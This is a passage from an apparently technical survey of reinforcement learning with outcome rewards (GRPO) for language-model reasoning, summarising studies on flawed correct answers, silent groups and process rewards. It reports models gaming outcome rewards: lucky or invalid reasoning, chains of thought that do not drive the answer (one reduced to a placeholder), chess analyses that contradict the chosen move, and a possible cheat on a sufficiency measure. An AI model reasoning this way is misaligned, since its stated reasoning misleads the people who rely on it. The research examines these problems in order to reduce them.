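(Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which gives advantages of +0.54 and −1.62.) GRPO reinforces the flawed solutions exactly as much as the sound ones. If the reward counted the two flawed rollouts as failures, four rollouts would get +1 and four would get −1.

An outcome reward can also reinforce wrong steps and discourage right ones, because every token in a rollout shares one advantage. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each step of a GRPO-trained model's solutions to 500 maths problems, without telling it whether the final answer was right. Training would have reinforced the 6.6% of steps that were wrong in solutions with correct answers, and discouraged the 51.5% that were right in solutions with incorrect answers.

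Flawed reasoning also produces wrong answers, which count against it, and a theorem covered in the next section gives conditions under which it becomes less likely on average. But whenever it produces a right answer, the reward reinforces the flawed reasoning.

### A group with only right answers

If all eight answers are correct, every reward equals the mean of 1 and the standard deviation is zero. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so in practice programs set every advantage to zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong. Researchers call these zero-variance groups, or silent groups, because the outcome reward gives no signal.

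If the model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, a group of *G* rollouts is silent with probability

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*.

| Chance of a correct answer | Silent groups, with eight rollouts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 75% | 10% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

Doubling the group to 16 rollouts would lower the figure at 95% from 66% to 44%, but it would also double the cost.

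Silent groups are common. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer each of 37,970 maths questions eight times before any training. On 51.4% of the questions, it was right either every time or never. In Yu and colleagues' training run, the share of silent groups rose from 53.6% early on to 61.8% late. These figures combine groups where every answer is right with groups where every answer is wrong, but the first kind becomes more common as a model improves. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports a steady rise in the questions that the model always answered correctly.

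Some versions of GRPO also penalise the model for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually its own starting point. When all the answers in a group get the same reward, only this penalty changes the parameters. It pulls the model back towards the reference model's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was sound.

### How this compares with supervised learning

When all eight rollouts for a question are correct, GRPO gives each an advantage of exactly zero, so nothing corrects a bad reason behind a right answer. A classifier similarly gets little correction on a photograph it has already fitted, but its signal fades gradually, and at 99% confidence the residual is still 0.01. The GRPO signal can also return abruptly, because the next eight rollouts for the same question may include a failure.

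A mixed group is worse than a photograph the model already fits, because it strengthens the flaw. Supervised learning also strengthens the background rule early in training, but its target is the label, so a photograph of a gull over the sea strengthens the model's use of the bird as well as the water. In GRPO, the target is the text the model wrote, so a rollout that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning reinforces that reasoning. Sound reasoning is reinforced only if it appears in another rollout.

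Each token's update still depends on the residual, because it is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by the advantage. Tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty therefore contribute little. But the advantage doesn't shrink as a flawed method becomes more common. If five of the six correct rollouts in the example used the flawed method, each would still get an advantage of +0.58.

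### Discarding silent groups

When a question's rollouts are all right or all wrong, they contribute nothing to the batch's gradient, which becomes smaller and noisier. DAPO addresses this with dynamic sampling, which generates 16 rollouts per question, discards the questions with uniform results, and continues until the batch is full. Adding this step to DAPO's other changes raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%.

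The discarded rollouts still take computing time. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found in *No Prompt Left Behind* that generating rollouts took about half the time of each training step. Other systems therefore try to avoid silent groups before generating anything. Koyluoglu's method sorts questions into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. During training, it keeps an estimate of how much the rewards vary in each bin and draws most questions from the bins where they vary most. This removed 55% to 96% of the silent groups, depending on the setup. DAPO needed about twice as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy.

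Both approaches concentrate training on questions that the model sometimes gets right. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling biases training towards a narrow range of medium-difficulty questions, and proposes sampling more rollouts for hard questions until some succeed.

### What the discarded groups might contain

If a bad rule happens to give a model the right answer to every training question of a certain type, every answer it samples for those questions will be correct. The training system will then drop those groups of answers or stop choosing the questions. Similarly, if Waterbirds had no mismatched backgrounds, a model that classified birds by background would make no training errors, so the error set would be empty.

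These groups provide no outcome signal, but by dropping them the developer loses the chance to check their solutions in another way. Someone who inspects only the batches used for training would never see those solutions.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often flawed positives occur in all-correct and mixed groups. The nearest evidence is from *ProcessBench* (2024), which covers datasets of different difficulty. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% for GSM8K (grade-school problems), 18.8% for MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. This suggests that flaws are concentrated in hard questions, which are less likely to produce all-correct groups. But if a shortcut always works on a hard question, the model's success rate will make that question look easy, and a comparison between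 datasets can't detect this.

*Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even questions models usually get right can have flawed solutions. People checked solutions to 100 problems that four small models had all answered correctly, without knowing which model had written each one. For the model trained with ordinary GRPO, 32% of the solutions contained an unresolved error or did not adequately support the answer. These problems are probably easier than average, but one correct answer from each of four models doesn't show that any one model would get eight out of eight, so the share of flawed solutions in silent groups remains unknown.

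### Getting a signal from all-correct groups

Several methods restore training on these groups, but most of them reward all the solutions or reward them for something other than soundness.

The simplest approach is to reinforce every correct rollout. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) replace the group's observed success rate with a more cautious estimate. Eight successes out of eight then count as a 90% success rate, and every rollout gets the same small positive advantage. Zero-padding adds imaginary failures to the group. Adding two failures to the eight successes gives a mean reward of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so each real rollout gets an advantage of +0.5. Neither method can distinguish sound reasoning from flawed reasoning, so both reinforce flawed solutions to which ordinary GRPO would give zero advantage.

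#### RL-ZVP

Le and colleagues' method, RL-ZVP, varies the advantage from token to token. In an all-correct group, the token at position *t* gets

*Aₜ* = α*Hₜ*,

where α is a small constant and *Hₜ* is the entropy of the model's prediction at that point, a measure of its uncertainty. If the model is certain of the next token, the entropy and the advantage are both zero. If it is torn between two equally likely tokens, the entropy is 0.69, and with α = 0.1 the advantage is 0.069. In all-wrong groups, every token gets a penalty, which is smaller where the entropy is higher. The idea is that uncertain tokens tend to mark the decisions in a piece of reasoning, while certain ones mostly complete a phrase or a calculation.

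Compared with GRPO, RL-ZVP raised average accuracy on six maths tests by 2.8 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 5.2 points for one with 8 billion. On three of these tests, the smaller model averaged 49.9% with RL-ZVP. Removing the signal from all-correct groups lowered this to 47.3%, close to GRPO's 46.8%. Giving every token the same advantage instead of scaling it by entropy lowered the average to 46.9%.

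These results show that the signal is useful, but it reflects the model's uncertainty, not the validity of its steps. If the model takes an unjustified step while uncertain, RL-ZVP reinforces it as strongly as a good step taken with the same uncertainty. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) makes a related criticism and uses a different token-level measure, which it presents as a guide to whether each token is correct. When both methods were trained only on silent groups, its method scored 3.2% higher on average than RL-ZVP, but this comparison was also based on final answers.

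#### SCOPE-RL

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, do look at the steps. The first stage of their method helps the model with hard problems by breaking them into smaller questions. In the second stage, a language model acts as a judge and labels every step of each correct rollout as useful, mechanical, redundant, an unnecessary reversal, or an error. The reward is zero for a wrong answer and otherwise

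*Q* = *S* × Φ × κ,

where *S* is the share of useful steps, Φ is a penalty for the other four kinds, and κ is a factor that falls as the number of steps grows. If *r* is the share of steps with a given label, Φ contains a factor of 1 − 0.40*r* for errors, 1 − 0.25*r* for reversals, 1 − 0.20*r* for redundant steps and 1 − 0.05*r* for mechanical ones.

A few hypothetical solutions show how these parts combine.

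| Solution | Steps | Useful | Mechanical | Errors | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0.314 |
| Flawed | 10 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.303 |
| Sound, twice as long | 20 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0.273 |
| Sound, more routine steps | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.267 |

The error lowers the flawed solution's reward by only about 4%, and that solution still scores higher than two sound solutions that are longer or more routine. The signal therefore combines soundness with usefulness and brevity.

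GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even a small difference in reward produces large advantages in an all-correct group. With six copies of the first solution, which is sound, and two of the second, which is flawed, the sound ones get +0.58 and the flawed ones −1.73, the same as if the flawed ones had been wrong answers. In a mixed group, the gap between right and wrong answers has the largest effect. With four copies of the first solution, two of the second and two wrong answers, the advantages are +0.60, +0.52 and −1.73, respectively. SCOPE-RL can therefore discourage a flaw when every answer in the group is correct and still reinforce the same flaw when some are wrong.

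Most of SCOPE-RL's gain in accuracy came from its first stage. In one experiment, average accuracy was 55.8% with GRPO, 65.9% after the first stage and 66.4% after the second. The second stage mainly shortened the solutions, by about 16%, and raised the share of useful steps from 60.7% to 64.5%. Three experts compared pairs of correct solutions from SCOPE-RL and GRPO. They preferred SCOPE-RL's for conciseness in 72% of pairs and for logical coherence in 59.5%. Logical coherence had the smallest margin of the five qualities they judged.

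#### Agreement and deliberate mistakes

Son and colleagues reward each correct rollout for resembling the other rollouts in its group. The audit of 100 problems found serious flaws in 18% of the resulting model's solutions, compared with 32% for the model trained with GRPO. The audit is direct evidence about reasoning, but resemblance is only an indirect sign of soundness. In an earlier comparison, 22% of the correct solutions most similar to the others were flawed, compared with 35% of the least similar. If all eight rollouts share a flaw, comparing them will not reveal it.

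In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies by training only on questions the untrained model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. In the most effective remedy, the model deliberately wrote two wrong solutions to go with six correct ones. The table gives average scores on eight tests of maths, reasoning and instruction following.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
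|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| GRPO with two imaginary failures | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| GRPO with three imaginary failures | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| GRPO with a judge's score for reasoning | 30.0 | 38.2 |
| GRPO with two deliberately wrong solutions | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Reinforcing every success equally helped the smaller model and harmed the larger one. Deliberate mistakes helped both, but the advantages are the same as in this section's first example (+0.58 for each correct answer and −1.73 for each wrong one), so a correct answer with flawed reasoning still gains as much as one with sound reasoning. The judge's score is the only remedy in the table that directly addresses whether the reasoning is sound. It brought little or no improvement, but the tests mostly check final answers and could miss better reasoning.

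A related method starts the model partway through a failed solution. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives the example of asking how many of 50 students can score above the class average. Seven of eight rollouts correctly answered 49, and one answered 25, wrongly assuming that at most half the class can be above average. When the model had to continue from the opening part of the failed solution, four of eight rollouts still reached 49. Here the outcome reward does act against a bad rule, because the rule gives a wrong answer, but the method needs at least one such failure to start from.

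### Favouring hard questions

Just Train Twice gives more weight to examples that a first model gets wrong, and giving more weight to questions that a language model usually gets wrong looks like the same idea. GRPO already does this to some extent for individual successes. If a share *p* of the rollouts is correct, each correct one has an advantage of

√((1 − *p*) / *p*).

A correct answer's advantage is 0.38 when seven of eight answers are correct and 2.65 when only one is. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) further increases the advantage of rare correct answers. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives more weight to questions with a low or even zero success rate.

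The analogy fails because a misclassified photograph comes with a correct label. However badly a classifier does on a waterbird in a forest, training on the label "waterbird" moves it towards the right answer. On a hard question, a language model has only its own rare correct answers to imitate, and these are more likely to be lucky than its correct answers on easier questions. Suppose that whenever the model fails to reason soundly, it has a 5% chance of answering correctly. On a question that it solves soundly 90% of the time, fewer than 1% of its correct answers are lucky. If it solves the question soundly only 2% of the time, 71% of them are lucky.

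*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports this kind of damage. The researchers trained models on easy, medium or hard maths problems, and classed a problem as hard if the model had failed it in all eight initial attempts. Medium problems helped most and hard ones least, and training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full set. When the researchers trained models on single problems, some hard ones improved accuracy on other problems, but many sharply reduced it, sometimes to below its level before this training. In one case, the model answered a geometry problem with the number 40 and no reasoning, and received the full reward because 40 was correct.

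Hard questions also need not be counterexamples to a shortcut. A maths problem may be hard just because it is long, and such a problem provides no evidence against a bad rule that works on easier ones. The question about the class average is closer to a mismatched photograph, because the bad rule gives a wrong answer but the model can still find the right one.

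## Does outcome reward remove bad reasoning by itself?

An outcome reward removes bad reasoning only to the extent that bad reasoning leads to wrong answers. In competition maths, one team found that the reasoning behind correct answers steadily improved during outcome-only training, while another found that the share of correct solutions with flaws stayed at about 30% throughout. On puzzles and chess, models often ended up writing reasoning that was false, vague or irrelevant to their answers. The researchers measured different faults on different tasks, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

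### A proof that GRPO favours sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the best case for outcome rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They define α as the probability that a rollout with sound reasoning (logically accurate and complete) reaches the correct answer, and β as the same probability for a rollout with unsound reasoning. They prove that if α is greater than β, GRPO on average gives sound rollouts a positive advantage and unsound ones a negative advantage, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

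The proof is short. If a share *p* of the rollouts is sound, the average reward is

μ = *p*α + (1 − *p*)β.

With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantage in a large group is

(α − μ)/σ = (1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ for sound rollouts, and

(β − μ)/σ = −*p*(α − β)/σ for unsound ones.

If α exceeds β, the first is positive and the second is negative.

Suppose half the rollouts are sound, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3. The mean reward is then 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49.

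| Reasoning | Answer | Share of rollouts | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 45% | +0.82 |
| Sound | Wrong | 5% | −1.22 |
| Unsound | Right | 15% | +0.82 |
| Unsound | Wrong | 35% | −1.22 |

The average is +0.61 for sound reasoning and −0.61 for unsound reasoning. A correct answer reached by unsound reasoning still gets +0.82, but the average for unsound reasoning is negative because it fails more than twice as often as it succeeds.

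Wen and colleagues expect this process to speed itself up. They argue that α should rise and β should fall as training goes on, which would widen the gap between them.

### When bad reasoning usually works

The size of the effect depends on that gap. If α is 0.99 and β is 0.95, the average advantages shrink to about +0.12 and −0.12. The theorem also assumes a large group with both right and wrong answers. At these success rates, 78% of groups of eight would have only right answers and so give no signal.

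If β exceeds α, the signs reverse. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.9, sound reasoning gets −0.35 on average and unsound reasoning gets +0.35. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO could reinforce a model's existing biases if they happen to produce right answers. But β should rarely exceed α under their strict definition of soundness, because a complete and valid argument ends in the right answer unless the model miscopies its result or runs out of space, or the answer key is wrong. The more realistic danger is a bad rule that works on nearly every training question, which makes β almost as high as α.

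The theorem also groups all unsound rollouts together, and β is their average success rate. In the first example, suppose that a fifth of the unsound rollouts use a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, and the rest are right 15% of the time. β is still 0.3 and the theorem still holds, but the shortcut's average advantage is +0.61, the same as for sound reasoning. Training would then replace the other unsound reasoning with a mix of sound reasoning and the shortcut. The remaining unsound reasoning would be right more often, so β could rise instead of falling.

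### Counting only well-reasoned answers

Wen and colleagues developed their theory to explain a puzzling pattern in Pass@K, a common measure of the probability that at least one of *K* attempts at a question gives the right answer. Outcome-trained models do better than their base models (the models before this training) on a single attempt, but the base models often catch up or overtake them when both get many attempts. Some researchers concluded that the training only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce.

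Wen and colleagues suspected that the base models were reaching some of their right answers through bad reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. If *d* of *n* sampled attempts meet that standard, the estimate for one question is

1 − C(*n* − *d*, *K*) / C(*n*, *K*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, six had the right answer and four of those were sound. For two attempts, Pass@K is 96% and CoT-Pass@K is 79%.

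On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up on Pass@K with a version trained by the DAPO method, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which came out after the base model's training data was collected. On two easier sets, Math-500 and AMC23, the benefit of DAPO training was less clear because the base model also found sound solutions within a few attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which, unlike the training data, contains many physics problems and free-form answers.

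The base model can reach correct answers through badly flawed reasoning. On a problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola, it wrongly assumed that the rhombus must be a square and put the crossing point of its diagonals in the wrong place, but still got the correct answer, 480. Another problem was to count the rectangles that fit inside a regular 12-sided polygon, with each rectangle's sides lying along the polygon's sides or diagonals. The model considered only 36 of the 66 sides and diagonals, counted every pair of them, divided by two and got the correct answer, 315.

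#### A model as judge

Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to check by hand, so they used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, as the judge. It checked each solution three times, and they reported results under three rules, which required a solution to pass at least one check, at least two, or all three. They also read some of the model's verdicts on the hardest problems and found them reliable.

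Because the same model reads the same text in all three checks, it will probably repeat some of its mistakes. If its errors were independent, a judge that wrongly passes 20% of bad solutions would pass fewer than 1% of them all three times. Repeated mistakes would raise that rate. The judge also treats missing steps as errors. In one solution, the base model jumps from an unfinished volume calculation to the correct answer, 104. Part of the gap between the models may therefore reflect how fully they write out their work.

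#### Reasoning during training

To see when the reasoning improves, Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training and had the same model judge solutions produced during training. Among correct answers, the share with sound reasoning rose from the first steps onward, on both easy and hard training questions. This is good evidence that an outcome reward can improve reasoning that it never evaluates.

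But the improvement was slow and incomplete. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those solutions still contained flaws. GRPO has almost no signal left on these questions. On hard questions, the share of answers that were right grew faster than the share of right answers that had sound reasoning.

### Flaws that persist

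*FAPO* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome reward and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to look for rollouts that reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Accuracy rose steadily, but these stayed at around 30% of correct rollouts.

This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the share of all rollouts that are sound. Suppose sound reasoning always gives the right answer, and accuracy rises from 30% to 60% while the flawed share of correct rollouts stays at 30%. Sound rollouts then double from 21% to 42% of the total, as the theorem predicts, but correct rollouts with flawed reasoning also double, from 9% to 18%. The success rate of unsound rollouts, β, nearly triples from 11% (9 out of 79) to 31% (18 out of 58), contrary to what Wen and colleagues expect.

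Human graders found even more flaws in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two leading open models of early 2025. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had both models solve the problems in MathOlympiadEval, a test they built from competition questions. Maths graduate students with competition experience then checked the reasoning, with three rounds of review. The table covers the 146 problems that ask for an answer rather than a proof.

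| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 88.1% | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 41.9% | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning, a public dataset | 56 | 92.9% | 57.7% |
| All | 146 | 80.1% | 49.6% |

Overall, the models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly but reasoned soundly on only 39.7%. Of the flawed solutions, the graders classed about 60% as logical fallacies and 34% as guesses, which included assuming that a pattern seen in a few cases always holds. Generalizing this way leaves a serious gap in a proof, but it is sensible when only the final number counts. Guo and colleagues did not test the models before outcome training, so we know that plenty of bad reasoning remained afterward, but not whether training had increased or reduced it.

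### Penalising flawed successes

*FAPO* argues that flawed positives, correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, aren't always harmful. It grouped questions by how often a model answered them correctly and found that flawed positives were most common where the success rate was low. Treating every flawed positive as a failure during training led to better final results on the 2024 AIME but slower progress at first. The paper calls flawed positives "stepping stones" because a model that can't yet solve a problem properly can still learn something useful from a partly correct solution.

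The evidence from grouping is indirect because it compares easy questions with hard ones, rather than the same question at different times. The slower start is more direct evidence that flawed successes help early in training.

Their method therefore changes how it treats flawed successes as the model improves. The reward is 1 for a right answer with sound reasoning, −1 for a wrong answer, and 1 − λ for a right answer with flawed reasoning. By default λ = 1, so a flawed success earns 0. That is above the group's average when wrong answers outnumber right answers with sound reasoning, and below it when the reverse is true.

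| Group of eight | Sound and right | Flawed but right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

GRPO reinforces a flawed success when its group has more wrong answers than sound successes, and discourages it when there are fewer. In general, the switch happens when the ratio of sound successes to wrong answers passes 2/λ − 1. The penalty also restores a training signal to groups in which every answer is right but only some of the solutions are sound.

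Finding the flaws requires a fast and accurate judge. Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 97.9% of the flawed positives in a test set, but only 69.4% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. Such judges often objected to trivial things, such as an unsimplified fraction. After further training with an extra reward for locating the first error, the model caught 91.4% of the flawed positives, and 87.5% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. Using this judge added less than 20% to the training time.

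The table compares the resulting 32-billion-parameter model with one trained on outcomes alone. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| | 2024 AIME | 2025 AIME | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, outcome reward | 38.9% | 29.5% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy, FAPO | 42.4% | 33.5% | 53.1% |
| Flawed share of right answers, outcome reward | 15.5% | 10.9% | 45.7% |
| Flawed share of right answers, FAPO | 7.1% | 1.7% | 42.0% |

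Qwen3-32B estimated how many right answers had flawed reasoning, but it also labelled the judge's training data, so this is not an independent test. The researchers checked 20 right answers per model and dataset by hand and found fewer flawed ones with FAPO on all three datasets (2 against 4, 0 against 1, and 7 against 10), but these samples are very small. Flaws were much more common on the multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess.

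An earlier switch worked better for a 7-billion-parameter model. The model scored 32.1 without the penalty, 36.8 when the switch came at one sound success per wrong answer, and 39.6 when it came at one per two wrong answers. So flawed successes may be useful only for a short time. The researchers also tried rewarding the share of steps before the first error. The model learned to write only high-confidence steps and skip the rest, which made its reasoning harder to follow.

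### Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer

A model can also write reasoning that has little to do with how it answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to detect this.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after its first *k* tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability *pₖ* that it gives its original answer. They compare this with the probability after the full reasoning, *p_T*, and average over all the possible cuts:

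CIR = (1/*T*) Σ JS(*pₖ*, *p_T*).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With base-2 logarithms, a cut that lowers the probability from 95% to 5% contributes 0.71, and a cut that leaves it at 95% contributes nothing. A CIR near zero means the model's answer was already set before it started to write.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete every appearance of the answer from the text and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if that model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is valid.

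They trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection that includes puzzles, geometry, and list and grid manipulation. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, which means the reasoning had almost no effect on the answer.

Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer the same questions without any reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, this worked about as well, and slightly better on average. On the others, training with reasoning gave about 18 points higher accuracy. So the outcome reward had kept the reasoning useful mainly where the model needed it. In an extreme case, by the end of training, Llama 3.2 3B's reasoning for a number puzzle called futoshiki was just "reasoning process here", a placeholder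 copied from its instructions.

Larger models and harder problems gave better results. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks, while SR generally improved for a 7-billion-parameter model. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. That 45-point gain in accuracy is below the 50-point threshold, so the threshold describes a pattern in one set of tasks, not a general rule.

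Two changes to training helped. The first was to train the model to imitate 64 worked solutions from a stronger model before outcome training. On eight tasks where both scores had been close to zero, this raised CIR after outcome training from 0.05 to about 0.4, and SR from less than 0.1 to about 0.65. The second was to add CIR or SR to the reward. Raising either score generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could cheat on SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but SR still improved when the researchers removed such copies.

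### False claims about chess positions

Chess allows a more exact test, because a program can check many of the claims in a model's reasoning. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained models to imitate 10,000 fixed-format analyses, which they generated from the evaluations of Stockfish, a very strong chess engine. Each analysis considers three moves and states, for example, whether a move captures a piece, how play might continue and how likely the move is to win. The researchers then trained the models using GRPO with a reward for the quality of the chosen move.

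The table shows how often the models found the best move, how far their stated win rates were from the engine's on average, and how often they chose the move they had given the highest win rate.

| Model | Training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistent choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Then outcome reward | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
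| Qwen3-8B | Then outcome and process rewards | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Then outcome reward | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Then outcome and process rewards | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

With the outcome reward alone, the models became much better at choosing moves, but their win-rate error grew by 46% and 112%. The second model contradicted its own analysis in more than two thirds of positions.

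Some of this decline is due to missing claims rather than false ones. Kim and colleagues count a missing win rate as an error of 100 points. For Qwen3-4B, the average error after outcome training was 100 points and consistency was zero, so the model had almost certainly stopped stating win rates. It still found the best move 54.6% of the time. The training did not reward stating win rates, and the model didn't need them to choose a move.

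#### Verifiable process supervision

Their remedy, verifiable process supervision, rewards the individual claims as well as the move. The total reward is

*R* = *R*(format) + *R*(move) + λ Σ *wₖrₖ*,

where *rₖ* is the score for one kind of claim and *wₖ* is its weight. A stated win rate earns full credit if it is within 0.1 points of the engine's, and the credit falls to zero at 10 points. There are seven kinds of claim, including whether a move gives check and whether the final choice matches the analysis. The fixed format lets a simple program find each claim, so training needs no language model as judge.

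The weights change during training so that the model works on what it still gets wrong. If *mₖ* is a running average of the model's score on claim *k*, the weight is proportional to

exp((1 − *mₖ*)/*T*),

where *T* controls how strongly the weights favour difficult claims, and no weight may fall below a set minimum. The models soon learned to recognise checks, so the weight on that claim dropped from 0.14 to 0.05. Predicting the best continuation stayed difficult, and its weight rose to 0.24.

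The method improved the reasoning without making the models worse at choosing moves. It also made the final choice depend more on the reasoning. When the researchers changed which move had the highest stated win rate, the final choice changed in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the model trained on outcomes alone. But the method needs a reliable source of truth for every claim, such as a chess engine.

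Kim and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in grade-school maths. Training Qwen3-0.6B with an outcome reward raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 44.6% to 76.0%, and the share of arithmetic statements that were correct from 63.8% to 65.8%. But the share of solutions whose final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. With process supervision, accuracy was 76.3%, 90.5% of arithmetic statements were correct, and the final answer matched the reasoning in 88.9% of solutions.

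### Invalid, unused and unclear reasoning

Reasoning can be invalid, unused by the model or unclear, and these faults don't always occur together. The solution that mistakes a rhombus for a square is invalid but easy to follow. The futoshiki placeholder contains no invalid step, but it is useless to a reader and the model doesn't use it. A chess analysis can be clear but false or irrelevant to the chosen move. The studies measured different combinations of these faults.

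| Study | Task | Fault | Judge | Change under outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Maths | Invalid or incomplete reasoning | 8B language model | Became less common among right answers |
| *FAPO* | Maths | Invalid steps | 32B language model | Stayed near 30% of right answers |
| Guo and colleagues | Olympiad maths | Invalid or unjustified steps | People | Unknown; about half of right answers after training |
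| Yu and colleagues | Puzzles and other tasks | Unused or unclear reasoning | Cutting the text; GPT-4o-mini | Worse on 19 and 17 of 40 tasks |
| Kim and colleagues | Chess | False, missing or contradictory claims | Program with a chess engine | Became much more common |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks. In a long calculation, an early mistake usually spoils the answer, so α is well above β and the outcome reward discourages mistakes. In chess, a model can choose the right move whether its stated win rate is true, false or missing, so α and β are nearly equal for that kind of claim. They are also nearly equal for puzzles that a model can solve without writing anything down.

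The maths results still differ, partly perhaps because the studies use different judges and definitions of a flaw. Wen and colleagues count missing steps as faults, whereas FAPO also counts heavy reliance on self-correction. Judges also vary widely in accuracy. Guo and colleagues tested how well language models could identify the flawed solutions in their dataset, using the F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and missed flaws. QwQ-32B scored 53%, o1 75% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83%. Calling every solution to the 146 answer problems flawed would score about 75% on those problems. QwQ-32B's score rose to 74% when it checked one step at a time and had a list of error types to look for.

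Model size also matters. Wen and colleagues' model had 32 billion parameters, while the model whose flaws persisted in FAPO had 7 billion. In chess, the reasoning of larger models took longer to deteriorate, but it still did. The win-rate error passed 90 points after about 200 training steps for an 8-billion-parameter model, 100 for a 4-billion one and 80 for a 1.7-billion one.

What a model learns before outcome training also matters. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that a chess model's reasoning stayed faithful to its final answer when the model was first trained to predict a sequence of moves, but not when it was first trained to predict only the best move. Gains from good examples do not always last. Yu and colleagues' worked solutions led to lasting improvements, but Kim and colleagues' models lost much of what they had learned from chess analyses. This is probably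 because the worked solutions showed steps that helped the model solve the puzzles, such as writing out a grid after each change, while the chess analyses included estimates that the model could not make accurately and did not need.

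## Rewards that look at the reasoning

An outcome reward gives a sound solution and a lucky one the same score, so developers who want to favour sound reasoning need other evidence. They have tried marking each solution against a checklist, training only on solutions whose steps look good, and having the model finish the same reasoning several times. All three methods raised accuracy in maths, and the first two also made flaws less common among right answers. But a judge of reasoning can itself be right for the wrong reasons, and penalising what a model writes can teach it to stop mentioning a fault that it still has.

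### Miracle steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with an outcome reward. Four annotators then examined the model's flawed positives and sorted the flaws into six kinds.

| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* isn't zero | 34 |
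| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
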